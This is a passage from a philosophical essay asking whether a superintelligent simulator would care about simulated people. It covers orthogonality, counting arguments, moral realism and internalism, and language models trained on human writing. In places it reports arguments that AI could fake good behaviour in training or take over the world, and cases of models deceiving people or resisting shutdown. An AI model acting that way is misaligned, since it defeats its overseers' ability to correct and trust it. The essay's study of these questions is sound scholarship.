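The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the AI couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips, by some more fundamental measure, and switch. Häggström answered that an AI that switched would have had a different goal all along, which was to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He concedes that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal. That assumption would be false if recognising a moral truth could by itself motivate a mind, whatever it wanted before.

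### People who change their goals

Humans seem to be a counterexample, since the things they want for their own sake do change. A man who lived for his career has a daughter and finds that he would give up the career for her. Someone reads about factory farms and starts to care about chickens.

Dung offers two answers. One is to count only our basic biological drives as final goals, since nobody gives up wanting oxygen after thinking it over. This saves the thesis but has two serious problems. Hunger strikers do override the drive to eat. And if our only final goals are things like food and air, then compassion isn't one of them, so a thesis about final goals has no bearing on whether a simulator could have compassion.

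Dung's other answer is that humans may differ from AI. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward that someone else has defined. A system can become excellent at getting almost any reward, however silly the results. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, instead of playing the game as intended. This is good evidence that skill at a narrow task can serve a pointless goal. Dung acknowledges that we don't know whether almost any reward could also produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence needs, or how far this point applies beyond reinforcement learning.

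Other explanations of why people's goals change support Dung's reply better. Häggström and Bostrom both suggest that people let their goals drift partly because they don't know exactly what their goals are. A man who tries the law, then the priesthood, then teaching may be finding out what he wanted all along. People also have many conflicting goals, as Müller and Cannon themselves point out when explaining why we reflect on goals. The person who starts to care about chickens probably already disliked cruelty and then learned something about chickens.

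So human reflection usually works on motives that are already there. If that is right, a simulator that wants only river bends, and knows it, could think for a million years without starting to care about the city. A simulator with many conflicting goals that it only half understands is harder to judge. If it already had some faint concern for the people it simulates, reflection might strengthen that concern or remove it, as when people talk themselves out of compassion.

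Häggström pictures a mind's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the mind reflects. If orthogonality holds, the mind could settle on almost any goal, whereas if reflection always led to one moral truth, every mind would settle on the same goal. There might also be a few dozen possible final goals, and the one a mind reached would then depend on its starting goal.

### Learning right and wrong with everything else

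*Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to things that matter ethically, such as harm. Removing one ability might then seriously damage the other, so engineers may not be able to leave morality out of a highly intelligent system as if it were an extra part.

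Part of the evidence comes from infants, who by nine months can tell what other people are trying to do. They may begin by using their own minds as a model, but this often leads them to wrong predictions, which pushes them to represent other people's wants and beliefs separately from their own. Three- and four-year-olds will question a rule from someone in authority if they think it is harmful or unfair. Among adults, psychopaths tend to have trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves, which doesn't fit their reputation for cold brilliance.

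Railton's argument is about what is likely. He does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so his argument doesn't refute the claim that high intelligence can serve any goal. Dung replies, as he does to Müller and Cannon, that learning about morality is not the same as caring about it. This reply is slightly hasty, because by "sensitivity" to ethical concerns Railton means responding appropriately as well as noticing. But the evidence for noticing is much stronger than the evidence for responding appropriately. An infant will keep being surprised by its mother unless it learns to track what she wants, whether or not it cares what she wants. Similarly, a card player can learn to read an opponent very well without wanting the opponent to do well.

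The evidence about psychopaths shows that two things often go wrong together in human brains, perhaps because of a common cause that a simulator lacks. Railton accepts that manipulative people can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. But he thinks they would be bad at building a community that shares what it learns, and no known human community consists mainly of people who play trust games selfishly. A civilisation of simulators may well have needed that kind of trust among its members, but the trust need not extend beyond the group, like the loyalty of wolves.

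### Goals under competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that a highly intelligent being could have making paperclips as its goal, and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality, but denies that such a goal would last. It argues that if minds compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence for its own sake should outcompete those with an arbitrary goal.

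The reason is that keeping a simple goal comes to take a lot of resources. "Paperclip" is a human idea about bent wire, so as the AI's understanding of physics changes, it must keep working out what counts as a paperclip in its new terms. It must also resist changes to itself that would make it more effective but less devoted to paperclips. Its rivals don't have to do this work, and even a small difference can matter. If a rival starts level and its resources grow by 1% more than the paperclip maker's in each period, it will have about twice as much after 70 periods.

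This argument works only while there are rivals. The essay considers the possibility that a single AI with a foolish goal gets ahead early and eliminates its competitors, and replies that the winner would still need intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its descendants. But the winner could value intelligence as a means to making paperclips. Without a rival to overtake it, losing 1% of its growth to an inefficient goal would do it no harm.

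A commenter also doubted that competition favours intelligence, because ants thrive with little of it and huge numbers of simple programs that copy themselves quickly might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The reply was that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That is true of ants, but it doesn't show that we could do the same to fast-copying programs.

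Even if the essay is right, a simulator that values its own intelligence above everything else has no more reason to save the people in the city by cancelling an earthquake than one that values river bends. It might prefer to use the computing power for itself.

### Values that tell a mind what to ignore

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) comes closest to denying that a superintelligence could have a single simple goal. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns can unfold in 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, ways. No computer could examine them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. Any intelligent agent must therefore ignore nearly everything, and Heylighen argues that its values determine what it attends to. Pain draws an animal's attention to injury, and a bitter taste warns it of poison. In this account, knowledge and values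 evolved together, so we can't separate them and attach the knowledge to any goal we like.

On this view, an AI obsessed with making paperclips would be helpless, because to remove every obstacle it would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots, nesting birds and endless other things. Heylighen adds that chatbots avoid this problem because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training text, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them.

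That may be a good reason to expect human values in a mind that learned from humans, but not in every intelligent mind. A simulator that wanted more river bends would need to notice rainfall and soft rock and to ignore poetry. Its values would shape everything it knew, as Heylighen says, but they would be about rivers. It wouldn't need to examine every possibility either. Deep Blue didn't, and it beat Kasparov with winning as its only goal. Heylighen replies that the shortcuts that work in chess don't work in the rest of the world. A general mind may need many values to guide its attention, but they could all be strange to us.

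### Counting possible minds

None of these arguments shows that intelligence by itself makes humane goals likely. Some people go further and try to show by counting that a simulator's goals are probably not humane:

1. Of all the final goals a mind could have, very few include human welfare.
2. We know of nothing that would have steered the simulator towards those few.
3. So it probably has one of the others.

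Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute a similar argument that AI systems will probably fake good behaviour during training because so many different goals would give them a reason to. They answer that, by the same reasoning, neural networks, the systems behind most modern AI, couldn't learn anything general. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems out of 100 million. Nearly every possible way of answering all 100 million that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, yet networks trained like this do well on problems they haven't seen.

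They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should spread belief evenly when we have no reason to favour any possibility. As with "kind", "cruel" and "indifferent", the answer depends on how we divide the possibilities. Suppose there are just ten things a simulator might care about, including river bends and the welfare of the people it simulates. The table shows three ways to apply the principle.

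| What we treat as equally likely | Chance that the simulator cares about its people |
| --- | --- |
| It cares about exactly one of the ten things | 1 in 10 |
| It cares about any combination of the ten, including none | 1 in 2 |
| It cares about exactly one thing, but we list bends in 91 different rivers separately | 1 in 100 |

The second row has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and half of them include the people. In the third row, the 91 rivers and the nine other things make 100 possibilities. We know the same amount about simulators in every row, yet the answer varies fiftyfold.

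Geometry has the same problem, because "random" has no definite meaning until we say how the choice is made. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random straight line drawn across a circle, from edge to edge, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The chance is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

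Defenders of counting reply that Belrose and Pope count the wrong things. Suppose a program is a string of ten zeros and ones. If a simple rule fixes three of the digits, 2⁷ or 128 programs follow it. If a complicated rule fixes eight, only four programs do. The simple rule is therefore 32 times as likely when we count programs, though the two are equally likely when we count rules. Addition is simpler than almost any list of wrong answers, so counting programs predicts that networks will learn to add. Steven Byrnes, in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, concludes that counting and favouring simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing.

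This answers the example about addition well, and it helps the pessimist, because the full range of human values would take a very long description. It is less clear that it counts against every kind of concern for others, because wanting less suffering might not be much more complicated than wanting more river bends. Belrose and Pope add that "simple" is ambiguous, since the length of a description depends on the language used.

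They also question whether a mind stores its goal separately from general machinery that could serve any goal. Such a mind would have to keep a lot of knowledge that was useless for its current goal in case it was given another, so training is unlikely to produce one. This is a reason to doubt that anyone could easily change a finished mind's goal, but it doesn't show that a mind shaped from the start to care about rivers would be harder to build than one shaped to care about people.

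Another defence, from a commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, is that the choice of division hardly matters, because human happiness gets a tiny share under almost every division. The post's author replies that this is just a counting argument about counting arguments, and compares it with an example from biology. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA strings that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse would produce something with legs. We would be wrong to conclude that clever animals rarely have legs, because evolution didn't pick DNA strings at random.

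The author still thinks that counting provides some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how the minds actually come about. The argument about the simulator therefore depends entirely on premise 2. If the simulator's ancestors were human, or if engineers built it and wanted it to be kind, then something did steer it towards humane goals, though perhaps unsuccessfully. If we know nothing about its origins, it would be rash to assume that it has the full range of human values, but we can't use a count to work out how likely it is to care whether the city survives.

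## Whether knowing what is right would move it to act

Moral philosophy offers a more direct reason to expect a simulator to care about the city. Perhaps some things really are right, a mind that clever would know which, and nobody can know that an act is right without feeling drawn to it. Häggström doubts this argument but takes it seriously, because it threatens his answer to Lindenfors, which assumed that a mind can keep its final goal whatever it learns. In steps it goes like this:

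1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants (moral realism).
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind can find out which ones.
3. A superintelligence would find out.
4. Whoever sincerely judges an act right is necessarily motivated, at least somewhat, to do it (motivational internalism).
5. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

Häggström calls the combination of realism, knowable moral truths and internalism the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He remarks that if it held, the universe would be beautifully benign, because any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter would try to make things better. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) examined moral realism and three other challenges to the usual account of what a superintelligence would want, and judged them all "far from conclusive".

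Moral realism alone would not protect humans. In Häggström's example, a machine that wants only to win at Go could learn that killing all humans would break more of the Ten Commandments than sparing them, and do so anyway. Even if the Ten Commandments were the one true morality, they would restrain the machine only if it discovered this and the discovery affected what it wanted.

### What metaethicists believe

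Metaethics is the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, in which 65.35% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% anti-realism. They were more evenly divided about motivation, with 41.18% favouring internalism and 44.80% favouring externalism, the view that a moral judgement motivates only people who also have a suitable desire.

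Given these two percentages, the share who accept both realism and internalism could be anywhere from 6.5%, if everyone who isn't a realist is an internalist, to 41.18%, if every internalist is a realist. If realists were exactly as likely as everyone else to be internalists, the share would be 0.6535 × 0.4118, or about 27%. Dung thinks it clear that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably below 27%.

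The reason is that three attractive claims are hard to combine:

- A moral judgement is a belief about how things are.
- A moral judgement necessarily motivates whoever makes it.
- A belief never motivates anyone without a separate desire.

The philosopher Michael Smith called this "the moral problem" in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. Many realists keep the first and third claims and give up the second, which makes them externalists. Many anti-realists keep the second and third and say a moral judgement is more like a desire than a belief. Häggström's argument needs the first two, so anyone who accepts the argument must reject the third, which is Hume's view.

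Even if we knew the exact overlap, we would know only how many experts hold both views, not how likely the views are to be true. The survey also included no question about whether a superintelligence would discover moral truths, although Dung notes that few philosophers now defend general scepticism about moral knowledge.

### Finding the moral truth

Häggström points out that intelligence includes the ability to avoid false beliefs, so a more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Likewise, if moral realism is false and no moral claim is true independently of what someone wants, a superintelligence will be less likely than we are to believe that one is. People can still be serious about morality without realism. Häggström, who is sceptical of realism, discusses ethics almost daily, and the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who thinks that moral statements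 express attitudes, says he is as certain as any realist that it is wrong to stomp babies. But Blackburn's certainty is no reason for a simulator that lacks his attitudes to adopt them.

If moral realism is true, moral knowledge might resemble mathematical knowledge. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, observes that a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who prove a theorem correctly will reach the same result. If moral truths are real in the same sense, she sees "a decent chance" that humans and AI would agree about them, though not a certainty, because how anyone discovers such truths is an open question.

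Intelligence would correct a simulator's errors about earthquakes much more reliably than its errors about right and wrong. Mathematicians agree about what counts as a proof, and a program like Lean can check one, but nobody has a comparable test for whether it is right to break a promise to help someone in need. Moral mistakes also differ from mistakes about the physical world, which tend to lead to failed predictions. A brilliant biologist who denied evolution would keep finding fossils and genes they couldn't explain. But a simulator that thinks our suffering doesn't matter can predict our screams just as accurately as one that thinks it does.

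We also can't assume that a being would find out what is right just because it could. Most people could learn Finnish but never do, and a simulator that wants only river bends may be no more interested in ethics than they are in Finnish.

Internalism makes this problem worse. If moral conclusions necessarily motivate, a simulator can foresee that reaching one might make it use computing power for something other than rivers. It then has a reason to avoid moral questions, like someone who enjoys meat and avoids films about slaughterhouses. It can do this without knowing the answers. It might still come across them while studying human beings for some other purpose, but we can't assume that it will choose to learn everything it can.

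### Hume, Kant and a coherent Caligula

In *What might superintelligences value?*, Tim Mulgan says the dispute over whether knowledge can change what we want goes back to Hume and Kant. On Hume's view, beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas desires are supposed to make the world fit them. Seeing rain should change your belief that it is dry outside, but it doesn't show that you were mistaken to want dry weather.

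A reader of Mulgan's essay adds that Hume accepted that learning can change some desires. If you want to drink what you think is a glass of gin, and then learn that it is gasoline, you will stop wanting to drink it. But you still want gin, so only your instrumental goal has changed.

Kant thought that reason alone could direct action. Suppose you borrow money by falsely promising to repay it. You are acting on the rule that people may make false promises when they need money. If everyone followed that rule, nobody would believe such promises, and you couldn't borrow money by making one. Kant concluded that reason forbids the false promise, however much you want the money.

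Mulgan says Kant's followers believe that some things are worth wanting and that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge. One reader objects that Kant's principle is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone to a particular end. On this reading, which seems closer to Kant, one simulator could love rivers and another music, as long as both kept within the same limits. Those limits might still protect the people in a simulated city, because Kant also held that we must never treat rational beings merely as a means. A simulator that let an earthquake bury them to see what happened to prices would seem to break this rule.

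The philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends a modern version of this view, on which anyone who acts coherently is already committed to morality. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, notes that if she is right, and if intelligence requires coherence, every superintelligence will be ethical. He also gives a reply from Allan Gibbard, who imagines a perfectly coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula. This Caligula wants as much suffering in the world as possible and has no false beliefs about how to produce it, and it is hard to say where his reasoning goes wrong.

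The philosopher Sharon Street calls people like this "ideally coherent eccentrics". She holds that what an agent has reason to do depends on the values it starts from, so a coherent Caligula would be making no mistake, though the rest of us would have excellent reasons to stop him. A moral realist can reply that Caligula is mistaken about the moral facts. But if his beliefs and aims already fit together perfectly, checking their coherence won't correct him, so the realist has to explain what would.

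### The amoralist

A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers on the duty to help strangers and give her students wise advice, yet never have felt any inclination to help a stranger. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist, and Dung suggests that some psychopaths may be real examples. If she sincerely judges that she ought to help but feels no motivation to do so, internalism is false.

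Many internalists respond by weakening their claim. According to conditional internalism, a moral judgement necessarily motivates people who meet a further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. This allows for someone with severe depression who knows he ought to visit his mother but feels no pull to go. It also makes the view much less useful for predicting how a simulator would act, since a simulator may have nothing like a normal human psychology.

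"Practically rational" sounds more promising, but it is ambiguous. If it means being good at planning, the professor could be practically rational. If it means responding properly to moral reasons, a practically rational being will certainly respond to them, but this leaves open our original question of whether a superintelligence would do so.

Strong internalists keep the original claim and say that the professor isn't really making moral judgements. Perhaps she uses "ought" in inverted commas, to report what other people call right, as the philosopher R. M. Hare suggested. Or perhaps she has never fully grasped the concept. Dung accepts strong internalism for the sake of argument and points out that someone with her learning and indifference could still exist. Strong internalists deny only that "moral judgement" is the right name for what she does.

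A superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism would imply only that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung says, is not comforting. Similarly, the fact that no bachelor is married doesn't prevent a bachelor from getting married. It only means that we stop calling him a bachelor afterwards.

This also shows that "knowing what is right" is ambiguous in Häggström's argument. It may mean only being able to answer moral questions as well as the professor does. A superintelligence would very probably learn to do that, but the knowledge needn't motivate it. If the phrase instead means making judgements that by definition come with motivation, we can't infer from great intelligence alone that a superintelligence would have such knowledge.

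The best reply is that an unmoved being fails to understand something. The philosopher John McDowell has argued that a kind person sees a situation differently from a callous one. The kind person sees a friend's distress as a reason to stay, and doesn't need a separate desire to help. On this view, the professor doesn't see some of what the kind person sees, and a mind that understood everything would see it. That may be true, but a superintelligence could fall short of understanding everything, and the professor shows how much a mind could know while lacking this kind of insight.

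Even genuine moral motivation may be outweighed by other motives. If a simulator had a weak desire to save the city and a strong desire to finish its study, it could sincerely sympathise with the people in the city and still let them die.

### Seeing what is worth wanting

Many people still think that a mind vastly smarter than ours would see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. They expect it to master mathematics and logic, whose truths aren't discovered by observation, and they see no reason why it would fail only when it came to value. Humans seem to have done something similar. Evolution shaped us to survive and reproduce, yet by thinking we have come to reject some of the attitudes it gave us, such as hostility to strangers.

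Dung reports Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception, and that most outstanding researchers in Germany and Austria soon left and spoke out against Hitler. This is weak evidence about superintelligence. Many of those researchers, including Albert Einstein, were Jewish and had reason to leave regardless of their moral insight. They were also human, so their intelligence may have helped them act on sympathies they already had.

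Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays might be a better example of a mistake that a clever mind would notice. Surely anyone who thought about it would realise that agony is just as bad on a Tuesday. Street tests this intuition by filling in the details. She imagines a woman called Hortense who books painful surgery for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she must hire thugs to drag her to the hospital and outwit a future self who will remember every detail of the plan.

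Hortense is clearly in trouble because she is in conflict with herself. The philosopher Richard Chappell notes in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that such fundamental changes of preference complicate the case. Street also describes a creature whose psychology changes every seven days, so that on Tuesdays it feels pain but minds it no more than the Buddha would. It can sensibly book surgery for a Tuesday. But Petersen suggests that it is really avoiding distress, as we do, and has none on Tuesdays.

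So incoherence may explain why indifference to future Tuesdays is plainly irrational in some cases, since it looks less irrational when it is coherent. Parfit could insist that Hortense would be wrong even if she never changed her mind. But the example doesn't clearly show that intelligence reveals what is worth wanting, rather than conflicts among the things one already wants. A simulator that wants river bends every day has no such conflict.

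A simulator that can suffer might well conclude that its own suffering is bad and try to avoid it, but it would need a further argument to conclude that the suffering of the people in the city is bad too. Parfit thought he had such an argument, based on the idea that the boundary between people is less deep than it seems.

### Petersen's argument from unfinished goals

Petersen uses Parfit's idea in the most detailed argument that a superintelligence would probably be moral. It doesn't depend on moral realism or internalism, and it starts from claims that Bostrom himself accepts:

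1. Nobody can program a complex goal in full detail.
2. So a superintelligence with a complex goal must learn what its goal is.
3. It can do so by making its aims and beliefs fit together.
4. Its aims must also fit with those of its future selves.
5. For a machine that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant.
6. The same holds looking back, so its goal must fit with the intentions of its makers, and in the end with everyone's goals.
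7. Looking for a goal that fits with everyone's goals is what ethical reasoning consists of.

Even the goal "maximise paperclips" is not fully specified. It leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, which could never hold a sheet of paper. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, a machine that turns all the paper and all the people into paperclips fails to achieve the goal, because nobody could use what it made.

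The second step is puzzling. If a machine revises its final goal to meet some standard, the goal it revised was never its final one, as Häggström told Lindenfors. If it revises the goal without a standard, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma", and *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) still presents it as a problem for anyone who hopes to teach an AI human values.

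He answers that the standard can be coherence, which is too formal to count as a goal but definite enough to guide learning. Charles Dickens's Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money. Even if we say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it, "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is hardly different from choosing a new final goal.

Once a machine can copy itself, it may be unclear which one made the plan. Bostrom suggests that it might then be better to follow the goal than the individual, and he calls a series of processes with the same values a "teleological thread". Petersen extends the thread back to the people who built the machine. On his account, the machine would ask why they wanted paperclips and would make useful ones. If its maker was a mad scientist taking revenge on the boss of an office supply store, the machine would see that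 her goals had origins too, and that no sharp line separates them from the goals of other humans.

This is the weakest part of the argument. Two things can be very different even if there is no sharp line between them, as noon and midnight are. And a mind can know where its goal came from without adopting the wider purposes behind it. A woman may understand that her parents gave her violin lessons to help her get into a good university, and keep playing only because she loves the sound.

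Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical", because his argument depends on several claims all being true, six in his own summary. If the six were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82% to give a 30% chance that all are true. He also allows that if someone could specify a paperclip completely, down to the alloy and the size, a machine might not need to learn anything more about its goal, and "we would still be in serious trouble".

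The argument is even less reassuring for people in a simulation. Petersen's machine takes its makers' goals into account, but we did not make the simulator. If the simulator saw us as part of its thread at all, it would see us as successors, and a coherent agent tries to pass its own goals on to its successors. It might therefore teach us to love river bends. The people in the city would benefit only if the simulator reached the sixth step and gave weight to everybody's goals, including those of people it had created.

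### A true morality that leaves us out

Even if Häggström's whole argument is sound, and the simulator knows what is right and acts on it, the people in the city might still be in danger. Häggström cites a possibility that Bostrom raised in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that the true morality tells us to produce as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that followed it would turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are much less efficient than that, so it would dismantle us too.

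Bostrom suggested a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion or so galaxies are turned into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. A simulator that also wanted to maximize pleasure, but had no interest in compromise, might delete the earthquake-stricken city and use the computing power to run happier minds.

The simulator would be morally motivated in the full sense, though few humans would recognise their own moral feelings in it. It would do what it judged right, even though that meant giving up some of the other things it wanted, and we are assuming that its judgement is correct.

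Hedonium is at least based on something people value, but Mulgan thinks a superintelligence's values could be stranger. Any rational agent wants knowledge, since knowledge helps with nearly every goal, and a superintelligence would not be content with our shallow understanding of the universe. It might discover a God, a cosmic purpose or some other source of values, and give up its earlier goals as a result. The purpose it found might have nothing to do with humans, so Mulgan calls it "illicitly anthropocentric" to assume, as we tend to, that such a discovery would make it kinder to us. In a second essay, *What If God Is Just Not That Into You?*, Mulgan considers the same possibility for the universe as a whole.

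Mulgan also argues that trying to build a friendly superintelligence might leave us worse off than building a cruder machine. To benefit us reliably, a superintelligence would have to know first-hand what it is like to have hopes that can fail and experiences that can hurt. That would make it a rational agent, and if Kantians are right, rational agents converge on the same values. So the machines we had made most capable of caring about us might be the ones that conclude we don't matter and "reluctantly" set us aside.

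Nobody has any evidence of such a purpose, and Mulgan doesn't say how likely it is. But someone who argues that a superintelligence would discover moral truths far beyond our own can't also assume that those truths will suit us. Sekatskaya similarly concludes that if an AI discovers that our values conflict with the true ones, it will have a duty to disobey us. If we are badly wrong about animals, for example, a morally perfect simulator with time to save only one building might choose the one that holds ten thousand chickens.

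Theologians face a version of this question. In *God's Own Ethics* (2017), the philosopher Mark Murphy asks whether an absolutely perfect being would have to follow the moral norms that apply to us. He distinguishes reasons that require an act from reasons that only justify it. If you could easily pull a drowning child from a pond, the child's welfare requires you to do it, unless you have a strong reason not to. Murphy argues that for a perfect being, the welfare of its creatures is only a justifying reason, so it could reasonably choose whether to help them. But he thinks it would never aim to harm them.

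Murphy uses this to answer the argument that the world's suffering shows there is no God. His conclusion doesn't apply directly to simulators, which Bostrom describes as natural and quite possibly finite beings. A simulator may be no more perfect than a talented engineer, who is certainly obliged to pull the child out of the pond. But if Murphy is right, even perfect goodness would not guarantee a rescue, so we can't conclude that a perfectly good being will save the city without asking what goodness requires of that kind of being.

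### Norms set by greater powers

Simulators might also be accountable to others. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean the beings whose preferences or agreements prevail on the largest scale. They could be simulators, galaxy-spanning civilisations, superintelligences or gods. He thinks a cosmic host probably exists and may have norms, much as countries have the Geneva Conventions.

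Bostrom argues that we would have reason to respect these norms, and so would any superintelligence we built. One reason is prudence, since powerful beings might reward or punish us. He also gives three possible moral reasons. The norms might be part of what makes acts right or wrong. We might owe them respect, as we do the rules of a house we are visiting, or the wishes of fellow passengers who all want the window open in a sleeping compartment. And beings that know far more than we do about everything else might also know more about morality.

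These reasons have limits. If everyone else in the compartment wanted to torment one of the passengers, you would have no duty to join in. Deferring to wiser beings is also difficult when they haven't told us what they think, and Bostrom accepts that our own moral thinking may then be the only evidence we have of theirs.

Even a superintelligence that understood all these reasons might not act on them. Bostrom expects superintelligences to comply with cosmic norms if they have prudential reasons to do so. Where the reasons are moral, he says, compliance may depend on whether a superintelligence has "intrinsic moral motivations". This is the same problem the amoralist raises, and the cosmic host's greater wisdom does not solve it.

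The norms might not favour us either. Bostrom lists several ways a cosmic host could divide influence, including one vote per person, one vote per civilisation, one vote per joule of free energy, and more votes for the powerful. People in a simulation have no energy of their own in the simulator's world, so they would have no votes if votes were given per joule. Bostrom says we shouldn't pick whichever scheme looks fairest to us and insist on it.

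Suppose the host's members have agreed never to interfere with a simulated world once it is running. A conscientious simulator would then let the earthquake happen, perhaps with great regret, and people in the city could not tell its restraint from indifference.

### Duty without sympathy, and sympathy without duty

A simulator could also share our moral conclusions without the feelings that usually go with them. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes moral intention, a commitment to act for a moral reason, from moral motivation, by which Lu means the desires and drives that push someone to act. People can have either without the other. You may intend to keep a promise out of duty when you have little desire to, or feel compassion for homeless people without planning to help them. Lu thinks an AI could likewise commit to acting on moral grounds without any of the feelings or desires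 we associate with morality.

The people in the city would do better with a simulator that felt no pity but had a principle of saving them than with one that pitied them and did nothing. They might never guess that it felt no pity. But appeals to feeling, such as crying and pleading, would not affect it, while pointing out that it had broken its own principle might.

A simulator might also care about us for our own sake without having any opinion about right and wrong, as a child can be fond of a hamster without having moral views about animals. This kind of concern doesn't depend on moral judgement, so neither the possibility of amoralists nor the falsity of moral realism would rule it out. Such a simulator might cancel the earthquake because it couldn't bear to watch, even if under a correct moral theory it should use the computing power elsewhere.

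This limits how far Häggström's argument could count against conclusion (6), that we have no reason to expect human moral motives in a simulator. If it were sound, the argument would give us reason to expect a simulator to do what is right. It would give us reason to expect the simulator to feel and act as a good human would only if the true morality were close to ours, which the argument does not show. A better way to assess whether a simulator would have human kindness is to look for whatever makes humans kind and ask whether the simulator has it.

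## What AI systems trained on human writing show

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain why it is wrong to let a city collapse in order to study its economy. They have never been children, gone hungry or needed a neighbour's help, which are the kinds of experience that probably cause human compassion. But they learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who had those experiences, so they are the best evidence we have on whether writing can pass on moral motives.

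Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and a program adjusts the model slightly each time to improve its predictions. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which part of the reward usually comes from another AI that judges whether the model's behaviour fits a written set of principles.

A model trained on human writing could learn what humans consider wrong, and talk as though it cared, while being no more motivated to act on it than a professor who writes well about helping strangers but never feels inclined to help one. People tend to assume that a more intelligent machine is also kinder, so it matters whether an experiment measures moral knowledge, moral talk or moral motivation.

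### Strange goals behind familiar speech

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) that current training gives an AI a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high scores. They think the world such an AI would most want is worthless by human standards, and that a superintelligence could take over and create it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction that Yudkowsky and Soares helped write, also says a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals.

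Their favourite comparison is with natural selection, which favoured people who left many descendants. It gave us a taste for sweet and fatty food and a desire for sex. People later invented ice cream and condoms, and they use both even though neither helps them leave more descendants. Someone who had seen only our ancestors' behaviour might have thought they wanted descendants above all.

On this view, human-like speech is weak evidence of human-like motives, because a model learns to predict what all sorts of people would write, and predicting people doesn't require sharing their motives.

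Some people who build these systems share part of the worry. OpenAI's chief scientist writes in the essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than ours. We therefore can't assume that it follows human principles by default or extends them to new situations as a human would.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), doubts that an AI's drives must be so strange. Natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors want reproductive fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. But a language model acquires concepts like honesty and harmlessness early, before most of the training that shapes its conduct, so its motives can form around them. Carlsmith accepts that a model might understand these concepts without caring about them, but thinks that having them so early makes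 it more likely that they will guide what it does.

Carlsmith also points out that fairly simple training has produced good behaviour that carries over to many new situations. People who treat each case of bad behaviour as evidence of alien motives should count the good cases too. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done it for reasons we can recognise, such as finishing a task, being helpful, or playing a character. Carlsmith knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI went rogue in pursuit of a truly strange goal.

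The argument about concepts is strong evidence that these systems have moral knowledge, since a model that didn't know what people mean by "cruel" would be bad at predicting novels. It is weaker evidence that they have moral motivation. In terms of the shared-cause test, any kindness a model has must come from different causes than ours, such as imitating kind people and being rewarded for it, and nobody knows how reliably those causes produce the same trait.

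*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* proposes instead to give a future AI something like our innate social and moral drives. According to the essay, what code would do this is an unsolved problem. If someone solved it, the AI would have something much closer to what causes kindness in humans, whatever text it was trained on.

Carlsmith still finds it quite plausible that the motives of current models would look very strange if we really understood them. So he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mostly about what would follow if they were strange.

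### Close enough to honesty

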